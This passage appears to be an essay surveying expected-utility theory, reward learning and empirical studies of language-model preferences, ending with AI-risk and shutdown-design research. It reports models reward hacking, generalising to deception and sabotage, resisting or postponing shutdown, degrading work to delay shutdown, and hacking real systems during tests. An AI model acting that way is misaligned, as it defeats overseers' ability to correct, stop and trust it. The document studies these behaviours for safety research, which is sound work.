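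Defenders of maximisation reply that searching has a cost. Suppose each new offer is equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and waiting for another costs the seller £2,000. If she already has an offer of £280,000, there is a one-in-five chance that the next will be higher, by £10,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting is £2,000, the same as the cost. A maximiser would therefore accept any offer above £280,000, just as the satisficer does. But the maximiser has to know the range of offers and calculate the threshold. Calculating it takes effort, and so does deciding how much effort to put into it.

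Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, avoids this regress by having the researcher do the calculation. Let H be the set of methods a particular brain could use to make a decision. The researcher looks for the method h in H with the highest value of

E[u(result of h)] − cost(h),

where the cost covers time and mental effort. The person doesn't have to solve this problem herself, because evolution or experience may have given her a method that comes close.

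Someone using the best method can look inconsistent. Suppose one of two answers is correct 70% of the time, and a person chooses between them by imagining possibilities, 70% of which favour that answer. If she follows the first possibility she imagines, she will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If she imagines three and follows the majority, she will be right 61% of the time. But if each possibility takes 5 seconds to imagine and acting takes 10, she gets 2.3 correct answers a minute with one possibility and only 1.5 with three. She does better by imagining just one, although she will then choose the less likely answer 30% of the time. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that people often do best by considering very few possibilities in this way.

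Researchers could use resource-rational analysis to justify any behaviour if they could decide afterwards how much time and effort thinking took, so it needs tests in which these demands and the benefits of thinking are known. Sripada describes experiments by Wouter Kool and colleagues in which people planned ahead more when the stakes were higher, but only if planning improved their results. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of planning against its benefits better than the idea that they just try harder when more is at stake. Resource-rational analysis keeps a utility function to explain why people use the methods they do, but it doesn't imply that their choices will satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It predicts that violations will become rarer as thinking takes less time and effort or the stakes rise.

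### What reward does to a network

Developers train many AI systems with a numerical reward, so it seems natural to expect the result to be a system that maximises reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner challenged this in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". In a common type of reinforcement learning, the program changes the network's parameters θ after each action a in situation s by

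Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability the network gave to that action, R is the reward and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Suppose a cleaning robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of litter or ignore it, and it picks it up. In a simple network with α = 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the probability that it will do so next time to 62%, and a reward of 2 raises it to 73%. The reward determines how much the network changes. It need not be something the network represents or wants.

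Turner imagines a person rewarding such a robot by pressing a button. The robot may come to understand that the button causes the reward, but training has strengthened its thoughts about litter rather than about buttons. It therefore has no particular reason to seize the button, even if that would produce far more reward than cleaning.

Whether the argument applies depends on the type of system. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learns to predict rewards and searches for moves that lead to a high predicted total, so it does aim at predicted reward. A network may also learn to aim at reward if reasoning about how people grade its work helps it get good grades. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that, during training on programming tasks, wrote out plans to make the tests pass without solving the problems. Turner's essay shows that training on reward doesn't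 automatically produce reward-seeking, but reward-seeking can still develop.

Turner and Quintin Pope later proposed shard theory, in which training produces many "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Their example is a toddler who gets a sugary reward from drinking juice. At first, the reward strengthens only her tendency to grab juice in front of her. As she learns more about the world, this juice shard may also lead her to walk to the kitchen where the juice is kept. Other shards, perhaps for her mother's company, form in other situations, and her behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strongly each one pushes her towards a plan.

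The best-known experiment on the idea used a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In 2023 Turner, Ulisse Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by altering them. They concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context. But one utility function that valued both the cheese and the corner, and accounted for distance, might also describe much of its behaviour.

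Training can also produce something closer to a single scale of value. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports on 20 networks trained separately on tasks like the monkeys' juice choices. All developed units for the value of an offer, the value of the chosen option and the choice itself, much like the cells Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory describes. These networks had to trade one good against another throughout training, whereas the maze network rarely had to choose between the cheese and the corner because the two were close together during training. This suggests that training settles the trade-offs it includes but may leave others unsettled.

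Nate Soares objected to shard theory in 2022, arguing that a more capable mind would reflect on its shards and revise them, so a newly trained network's values might be a poor guide to the values it ends up with. If the shards bargained, they might become a single utility maximiser, as in Wentworth and Lorell's argument about committees. Shard theory also lacks an agreed mathematical definition of a shard, so it is hard to say what behaviour would refute it.

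Two experiments from 2025 support the theory's account of reward. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner told a language model to cheat on programming tasks, discarded every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the remaining honest answers with the instruction to cheat removed. The model then cheated more than before. Its reasoning in the honest answers had often discussed cheating, and training seems to have reinforced that reasoning along with the answers.

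Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks whose tests were easy to cheat. Models that learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other settings. When the researchers told models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but their misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The same rewards for the same cheating had produced models with different dispositions, so an observer who knew only the reward function could not have predicted what the models would go on to do.

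## Whether language models have consistent preferences

Researchers can't infer a language model's preferences from its reward function, so they have asked models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function fits each model's answers. A well-known 2025 study found that one does, and that the fit was better for larger models. In 2026 several groups found models that did well on this kind of test but badly on others.

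### Fitting a utility to every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model picked each one. Since 500 events form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to choose which pairs to ask about, favouring those whose ranking was still uncertain.

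They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which lets its utility fluctuate from one answer to the next. The model should pick x over y with probability

P = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction equals 1 and the model should pick x 84% of the time. A program finds the averages and variances that best fit the recorded choices, and the researchers test them on pairs they have held back. The more accurate the predictions, the better one scale of value summarises the model's answers.

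Accuracy rose with model size. Circular preferences fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas random choices would form a circle a quarter of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of an election. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 37% for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

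Researchers could also read the utilities fairly accurately from the larger models' internal activity. This doesn't prove that the signal produces the choices, just as it doesn't for the neurons that track value in monkeys.

Omohundro and Yudkowsky would have predicted most of this, but one result fits their forecasts less well. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, it discounted hyperbolically, meaning that each extra month of delay mattered less than the one before. Among models with a consistent pattern of discounting, the larger ones were closer to hyperbolic. Strotz showed that anyone who discounts this way will generally want to revise her plans as a date approaches, but the experiment didn't test whether the models did.

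The method also found values that nobody had intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny having such a preference when asked directly.

### Making one option better

A fitted utility function has a separate number for each outcome, so a good fit doesn't show how the language model would rank an outcome that wasn't on the original list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They had a language model write six variants of each statement, three worse in one respect and three better. For instance, a statement about protecting a threatened species might range from a plan on paper to a full recovery. They kept 100 of these seven-step ladders, all of which a second model had ranked in the intended order.

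They compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each made up of seven win rates. If a model has a consistent ranking, improving an option should never make the model less likely to choose it:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

GPT-5.4 respected this order in 41.3% of its curves, or 58.6% when it reasoned before answering. The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%.

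| Model | Curves in order, without reasoning | Curves in order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test is strict because a single dip fails the whole curve, and one changed answer in 20 is enough to lower the win rate from 50% to 45%. If the six steps were independent, a model that kept the right order at each step 86% of the time would score about the same as GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and one that did so 91% of the time would match GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

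But the test is also lenient in one way, because a flat curve passes. A model that always rejected all seven versions of a statement would get a perfect score without responding to any of the improvements. This may partly explain Opus 4.6's high score, since its average win rates hardly rise from the bottom of a ladder to the top.

Models do much better on Ajayi and colleagues' less strict measures. On average, a curve that moves in only one direction could account for 93% of the variation in a model's seven win rates. A statistical test found a trend in 77.2% of the curves. Knowing an option's place on its ladder also helped to predict held-out choices. Given one case in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the predictions distinguished them correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the steps. Models therefore tend to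 favour better options, but improving an option doesn't reliably help it in any particular comparison.

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average, so the dips don't come from an inability to identify the better version.

Consistency didn't always increase with model size here, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Three models from one family are also weak evidence against a trend that Mazeika and colleagues found across 23 models. Reasoning seems to matter more than size. It raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by at least 17 percentage points, though it lowered GLM-4.5's score.

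### Portfolios and irrelevant options

Models are more consistent when the options differ in only two numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, giving the expected return and the standard deviation (a measure of risk) for each. The models had to answer without reasoning first. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Transitivity held in 86% to 100% of the scored triples. All 12 models were averse to risk, though the most cautious was nearly four times as averse as the least. A simple utility function, expected return minus a risk penalty, closely fitted the choices of the models whose internal scores the researchers could read.

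The models did worst when the choice included a third portfolio. This portfolio was inferior to both of the others, so adding it should not have changed the odds of choosing one over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.12 corresponds to roughly a fifteenfold change in the odds.

This condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. A model can violate it badly without changing its ranking. If the odds in favour of one portfolio fall from 1,000:1 to 65:1, the model will still nearly always choose it. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable but the strength of their preferences was not, so an irrelevant option matters mainly when the other two are close in value.

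*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested language models against the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that they complied more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose between gambles and certain sums almost exactly by their expected value. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, which an expected utility maximiser would do only if it suspected that the unknown odds were worse.

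Tak and colleagues also told the models to feel certain emotions. A prompt describing even mild fear stopped Qwen3-4B from gambling at all, while anger made it accept gambles that lost money on average. These prompts reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly, so the model's answers under each prompt were still fairly consistent with each other. But its attitude to risk changed with the prompt, much as a starling's choices depend on how hungry it is.

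### Moral rankings and the effect of averaging

Language models' moral choices are less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as a physical injury or an act of disloyalty. The wrongs violated seven moral principles, which form 21 pairs. The researchers presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, before any reasoning.

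In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's favoured answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. If 21 coin tosses had decided the answers, they would have fitted a ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. A model might instead switch between several rankings, as a person's moral priorities might vary with her mood, but only 13 sets fitted such a mixture.

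When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

When they averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, however, four of the five models had a clear ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. None of these matched the choices in any individual set. A small example with three wrongs shows how averaging can create a ranking:

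| | Chance of judging A worse than B | Chance of judging B worse than C | Chance of judging A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first set, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the second, it usually makes the opposite judgment about each pair. The averages rank A worst, then B, then C, although the judgments in each set form a cycle, so neither set gives a consistent ranking.

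Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders, because they noticed that a model with no strong preference often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Averaging turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict held-back choices much better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking one letter indicates indifference. Buchanan and Foster's results support part of this. When they offered the same portfolio as both options, most models strongly favoured one letter, but the bias had little effect when the portfolios clearly differed.

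### What a forced choice shows about completeness

Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more complete preferences, and Buchanan and Foster gave most of their models near-perfect scores for completeness, but neither group tested the completeness axiom itself. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively a model chose. But a model that is indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences without being decisive, and one with a preferential gap may still pick the same outcome every time out of habit. Buchanan and Foster scored completeness by whether a model answered with one of the letters on the menu, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76 because it often began its answer with something else.

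As with people, forcing a model to choose between two outcomes doesn't show whether it is indifferent between them or can't rank them. If a model keeps answering "A" whichever outcome is listed there, we could improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model now picks it in both positions, as we would expect if it had been indifferent.

Ajayi and colleagues' ladders come close to this test, because they improve an option step by step. A model that settled gaps in its preferences by picking a letter would have a win rate of 50% at several neighbouring steps, whereas a tie should produce 50% at one step at most. The strict measure doesn't separate these cases, because it accepts a plateau as well as a rise. If the model settled its gaps arbitrarily in some other way, its win rate would go up and down, and Ajayi and colleagues would count it as incoherent. Dips were most common for statements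 about personal freedom and religion. With reasoning, only 39% of the curves about personal freedom were in order, compared with 89% of those about life and species. We would expect both more gaps and more mistakes where values conflict, so this pattern doesn't show which of them caused the dips.

Experimenters could let models decline to choose, as Nielsen and Rigotti did with people. A model that declines might still have a preference, because it may have learned to avoid controversial questions.

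### Prices that disagree

Some programs go further than ranking and ask a language model how much a user would pay for something. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether these amounts agree with each other in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026). They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also showed the models two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

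Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the flights cost $220 and $360. The first is worth $180 more to her than it costs, and the second is worth $140 more, so the second would have to be $40 cheaper to match the first. If the model answers $10 when asked directly how much cheaper it would have to be, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

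Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to separate real disagreements from random variation. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and in 2% to 13% they clearly favoured opposite offers. The best-fitting dollar values typically differed from the models' answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but by 19% to 45% for hotels.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person no matter how much she spends, which is less plausible for rent than for a flight. The models were also judging what somebody else would pay, so their answers are at most indirect evidence about their own preferences. Still, a program that builds a utility function from one type of question may choose differently from a program that uses the other type.

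### Rankings that do not motivate

An expected utility maximiser should also act on its preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. It first fitted utilities to the choices seven models made between policies and between saving lives of different nationalities, religions and animal species. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

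Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Panels of three language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version had produced each.

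| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Favoured outcome, or one the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well, or no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task, or merely "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause at all | 40.5% |

The prospect of a favoured outcome made no reliable difference to the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but urging them to do well improved it in 25. The models were therefore capable of better work, and the judges could detect the improvement. The models also did weaker work for harmful causes, which shows that they respond to the consequences of their success, although Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

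The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case even a maximiser would have had no reason to make an effort. The result also doesn't mean that the rankings never affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

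These findings are compatible because the tests measure different properties. A model can rank a fixed list consistently if it responds to each description in a stable way. To rank new options as well, its response has to shift in the right direction when the description changes. Its dollar amounts will agree only if it uses the same unit for different kinds of question. And its preferences can lead it to write a better essay only if whatever produced the ranking is also active when the prompt asks for an essay. An agent that always consulted a single utility function would have all of these properties, but training doesn't have to produce them together. Shard theory, which holds that values are active only in certain contexts, would explain this split, but so would the simpler hypothesis that models have learned to answer questions about preferences in a consistent style.

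### Errors that vary between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach consistency through mistakes. A model that competently pursued the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, so they asked the same questions repeatedly and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

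Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questionnaires about AI safety, taking at least 30 samples for most questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among the Qwen3 models, this share fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend is noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Making these networks larger reduced their bias faster than their variance. They conclude that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, its failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

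A critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the paper confuses it with the ordinary meaning of the word. The objection is fair if we want to know whether models have a utility function. A model that expressed the same cyclic preferences on every run would have no variance, while an expected utility maximiser that made random arithmetic errors could have a lot. The measure is also a ratio, so it can rise even when a model becomes more consistent and more accurate. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

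A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion about reasoning length. The main experiment groups questions by how long models reason about them, but Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that models reason longer about harder questions. They therefore also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, and found more variance among the longer ones at similar accuracy. Question difficulty can't explain that difference, but a model may reason longer on runs where it is already unsure. The extra length would then result from the inconsistency rather than cause it.

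Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with clear right answers, where they saw little difference between what training rewards and what its designers want. They worry that where the two differ, the difference will account for most of the error as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong objective more consistently.

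## What the dispute changes for AI risk and alignment

DragonGod thinks the focus on expected utility maximisers in discussions of AI risk is somewhere between distracting and actively harmful, because it draws attention away from more plausible dangers and because people who recognise that an argument is bad may reasonably become less confident in its conclusion. DragonGod is concerned about goal-directed systems in general. Power helps with most goals, and some humans seek it without having a consistent utility function. Power-seeking AI systems may also be more useful to the people who deploy them and better at spreading. DragonGod expects humans to lose control of their future, perhaps through competition with many AI systems, but doesn't expect extinction in the near term.

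### What each danger requires

People often use expected utility maximisation to predict that advanced AI will seek resources, resist shutdown and ignore side constraints, which are rules about how it may pursue its goals. Each prediction depends on different assumptions.

Preferences about later outcomes and some ability to plan are enough for a system to seek resources. Suppose it takes two utility functions to represent an agent's preferences, one ranking the egg above the album and the other the reverse. More money would help the agent get a better egg or a better album, so both functions rank having more money above having less. By contrast, an expected utility maximiser that cares only about the next five seconds has little use for money.

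Resisting shutdown requires a preference for running longer. Most goals provide one, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it. Current AI agents sometimes fail to stop when asked, although nobody has shown that a single utility function governs them. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, then asked seven models to respond. The models had a tool to check that the request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they postponed, refused or carried on working in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models put the unfinished task first even after confirming that the request was genuine.

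Other models doubted the request. On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied when it had the checking tool but failed to stop 23% of the time without it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which three leading models often avoided shutdown, and a follow-up in which such resistance disappeared once researchers explained how to comply. Some of what looks like self-preservation may therefore be confusion about instructions.

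An expected utility maximiser can follow side constraints, because its utility function can give a low value to any outcome in which it breaks a rule. But the continuity axiom excludes absolute constraints, because it implies that a maximiser will accept a small enough risk of breaking the rule in exchange for any benefit. Systems that aren't maximisers can disregard rules too.

Recent incidents illustrate this, and they also show how much AI has changed since 2022, when DragonGod wrote that the most capable systems were not agents. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In September 2026, after a fourth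 incident, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though they had not tried to hide what they did.

A capable agent with a task and too little restraint is enough to explain these break-ins. That supports DragonGod's view that the danger doesn't depend on a utility function. However, the testers had asked the models to hack, so the incidents are weak evidence that AI agents seek power for themselves.

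### Why people keep using the model

One commenter on DragonGod's post defended the model by asking where a system's abilities come from. An ordinary program gets them from a programmer who foresees the situations it will meet and writes rules for them. A language model gets many of its abilities by imitating people. A system can also choose actions because it predicts they will achieve its goals, which lets it do things nobody has shown it. The commenter thought utility maximisation captures the essence of this process. A committee of subagents is more complicated, but it still gets its abilities from choosing actions by their results. The commenter expected imitation to produce systems as good as the best human at every task, but not far better ones.

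DragonGod replied that training a model to predict text could in principle take it well past human level. Another commenter pointed out that models trained on protein sequences learn to predict proteins without any human to imitate. But if Byrnes is right that training on problems with checkable answers pushes models to care about results, the original point becomes more relevant as developers rely on such training.

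Choosing actions by their results is still different from maximising expected utility, as the same commenter acknowledged. An agent could look up the expected utility of each action in a table somebody else had calculated, and so maximise without predicting anything. A group of maximisers could pursue results together without a single utility function. The defence is therefore a good reason to model capable AI as planning towards results, but not to assume that its preferences are complete or satisfy independence.

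The other defence is that no equally developed theory could replace expected utility theory. A broader class of agents is harder to reason about because its members have fewer properties in common. One defender added that nobody knows how to make even an expected utility maximiser safe, although the model leaves out many of the difficulties real systems would present. This is a sensible reason to study maximisers first, but researchers who study nothing else may overlook safe designs that violate the axioms.

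### Utility functions that may be safe

Even if capable AI systems do maximise expected utility, they may not be dangerous. Another LessWrong contributor illustrates this with two programs. The first trades shares purely for profit. The second gets a utility of 1 for copying the first program's trade if the trade is legal, or for making no trade if it isn't, and 0 for anything else. The second program maximises expected utility, but it never breaks the law.

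A utility function can also cover only a narrow part of the world. Chess programs play far better than any human, but they search only over legal moves, so they never try to hack the tournament's computers or unsettle their opponents, even if that would win them more games.

The contributor has doubts about whether developers will build such systems. A trading company learns its profit every day, but courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so a program is easier to train on profit than on legality. Developers could train an unconstrained agent, then train a second to imitate it except when the first breaks the rules. This might only double the cost, but a sufficiently capable first agent could do serious harm before anyone copied it. It is also hard to check whether a very capable system is following rules such as "don't deceive us".

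The contributor is unsure whether such constraints would survive once AI systems do the research that produces their successors, or how anyone could confirm this beforehand. Companies have commercial reasons to prefer constrained agents, but might abandon them in a race to build superintelligence. The contributor guesses that safety might require an extra trillion dollars and three years, or ten trillion dollars and ten years. Decision theory doesn't answer these questions about engineering and competition.

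### Using preferential gaps to allow shutdown

Thornley wants to use a violation of the axioms to make AI safer. Suppose an agent has a shutdown button. We want the agent to pursue its goals competently without preventing anyone from pressing the button or causing them to press it.

Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the pressing if it has the opposite preference. As Thorstad sets out the conditions, the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. The agent prefers higher chances of better lotteries and is indifferent to shifts of probability between equally good ones. It plans by working backwards from later choices, and it cares about the results of tampering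 with the button but not about the tampering itself.

An agent with complete preferences will leave the shutdown button alone only when it is exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing. A useful agent will rarely be exactly indifferent, because it has to respond to small improvements in its work.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until shutdown. Such an agent might prefer a two-hour run that makes ten paperclips to one that makes nine. But it would have no preference between any two-hour run and any three-hour run, however many paperclips each produced. The woman with the egg, by contrast, would give up the album if someone added enough money to the egg.

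In Thornley's terms, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference about how long it runs would not therefore resist shutdown half the time, because it never chooses between definite run lengths. Whatever it does, every length has some chance of occurring. He also argues that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. If an ice cream shop chooses your flavour by spinning a wheel and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. Likewise, the agent won't accept worse results at every run length to make a longer run more likely.

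In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip:

| | If shutdown comes after one step | If shutdown comes after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown. Thornley intends the proposal as a backup for cases like this, where training has given the agent a useless goal.

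The agent can still make long-term investments. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, it adds up its utilities for the possible run lengths and ignores how likely each length is. It then acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of shutdown. Suppose one plan earns the user $1 now, and another earns $3 later if the agent is still running. If dollars count equally at both run lengths, the first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. If the later payment were only $1.50, the agent would take the dollar now, even with a 99% chance of still running later. Designers could reduce this problem by training the agent to give longer runs more weight.

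Thornley discusses cases in which the argument fails. The agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button simply because that is the best site, so he recommends having several ways to shut it down. It might also treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips. Resisting could then look better in the second column of the table, though Thornley expects such an agent to spend very little on it. The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown, although exact copies of itself would share its gaps. (The proposal also assumes that the agent won't fill its gaps to avoid money pumps, as Thornley and Wentworth dispute.)

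### Training agents not to care when they stop

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested a training method on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agents can make a run longer by pressing a button that delays shutdown. They get less reward each time they repeat a run length, but they can't remember which lengths they chose before. Their best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as they can in that time.

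In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. On new grids, their networks collected an 11% or 17% larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than ordinarily trained networks did, depending on the training algorithm. The team also trained four language models on questions about when to shut down and what quality of work to deliver.

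They then gave the models a different kind of question, in which a model could lower the quality of its work to make a later shutdown more likely. In one example, doing so cut the score for a legal summary from 3 to 1 if shutdown came early and from 9 to 7 if it came late, but raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. Thornley's theory implies that an agent should never do this. The table gives the share of answers in which the models did:

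| Model | Ordinary training | New training | Ordinary training, small gains | New training, small gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The new training moved every model closer to what the theory requires but left them all far from it. The models still nearly always declined to influence shutdown when doing so would also have lowered the expected score, so the training did more than make their choices more random. Cullen and colleagues revised these results in October 2026, after finding that the order of the options had partly produced their earlier ones. The models were answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the experiment doesn't show how they would act as agents on real tasks.

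Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but prefers to drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes has a further reason to obey. This is a good objection to assuming that most agents will resist shutdown. But Thornley designed his proposal for agents that don't care about human wishes because their training failed. Thorstad doubts that imperfect training would produce an agent that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

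Thorstad also argues that the proposal makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can end a game after two steps with one coin, or press a button to play for five steps and collect two coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but one trained by the new method chooses at random, even if the longer game offers a thousand coins. The usefulness score in Cullen and colleagues' experiments doesn't measure this loss, as they acknowledge, because it compares an agent only with the best result possible in a game of the length it chose. The loss is hard to separate from the benefit, since an agent that would give something up for more time to finish its work also has a motive to resist shutdown.

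Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity instead of completeness. Their agent first compares options by whether they follow the current shutdown instruction, and considers its task only if they tie. In an ordinary utility function, a penalty of 1,000 for evading shutdown would fail whenever the task was worth more than that, whereas strict priority puts the instruction first however much the task is worth. However, they admit that an agent would find such preferences hard to learn from data on human choices. Strict priority also causes trouble with tiny risks, as in Bales's example of a system that violates continuity. If every option carried some chance of disobedience, the agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work to make that chance slightly smaller.

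### Human values as a utility function

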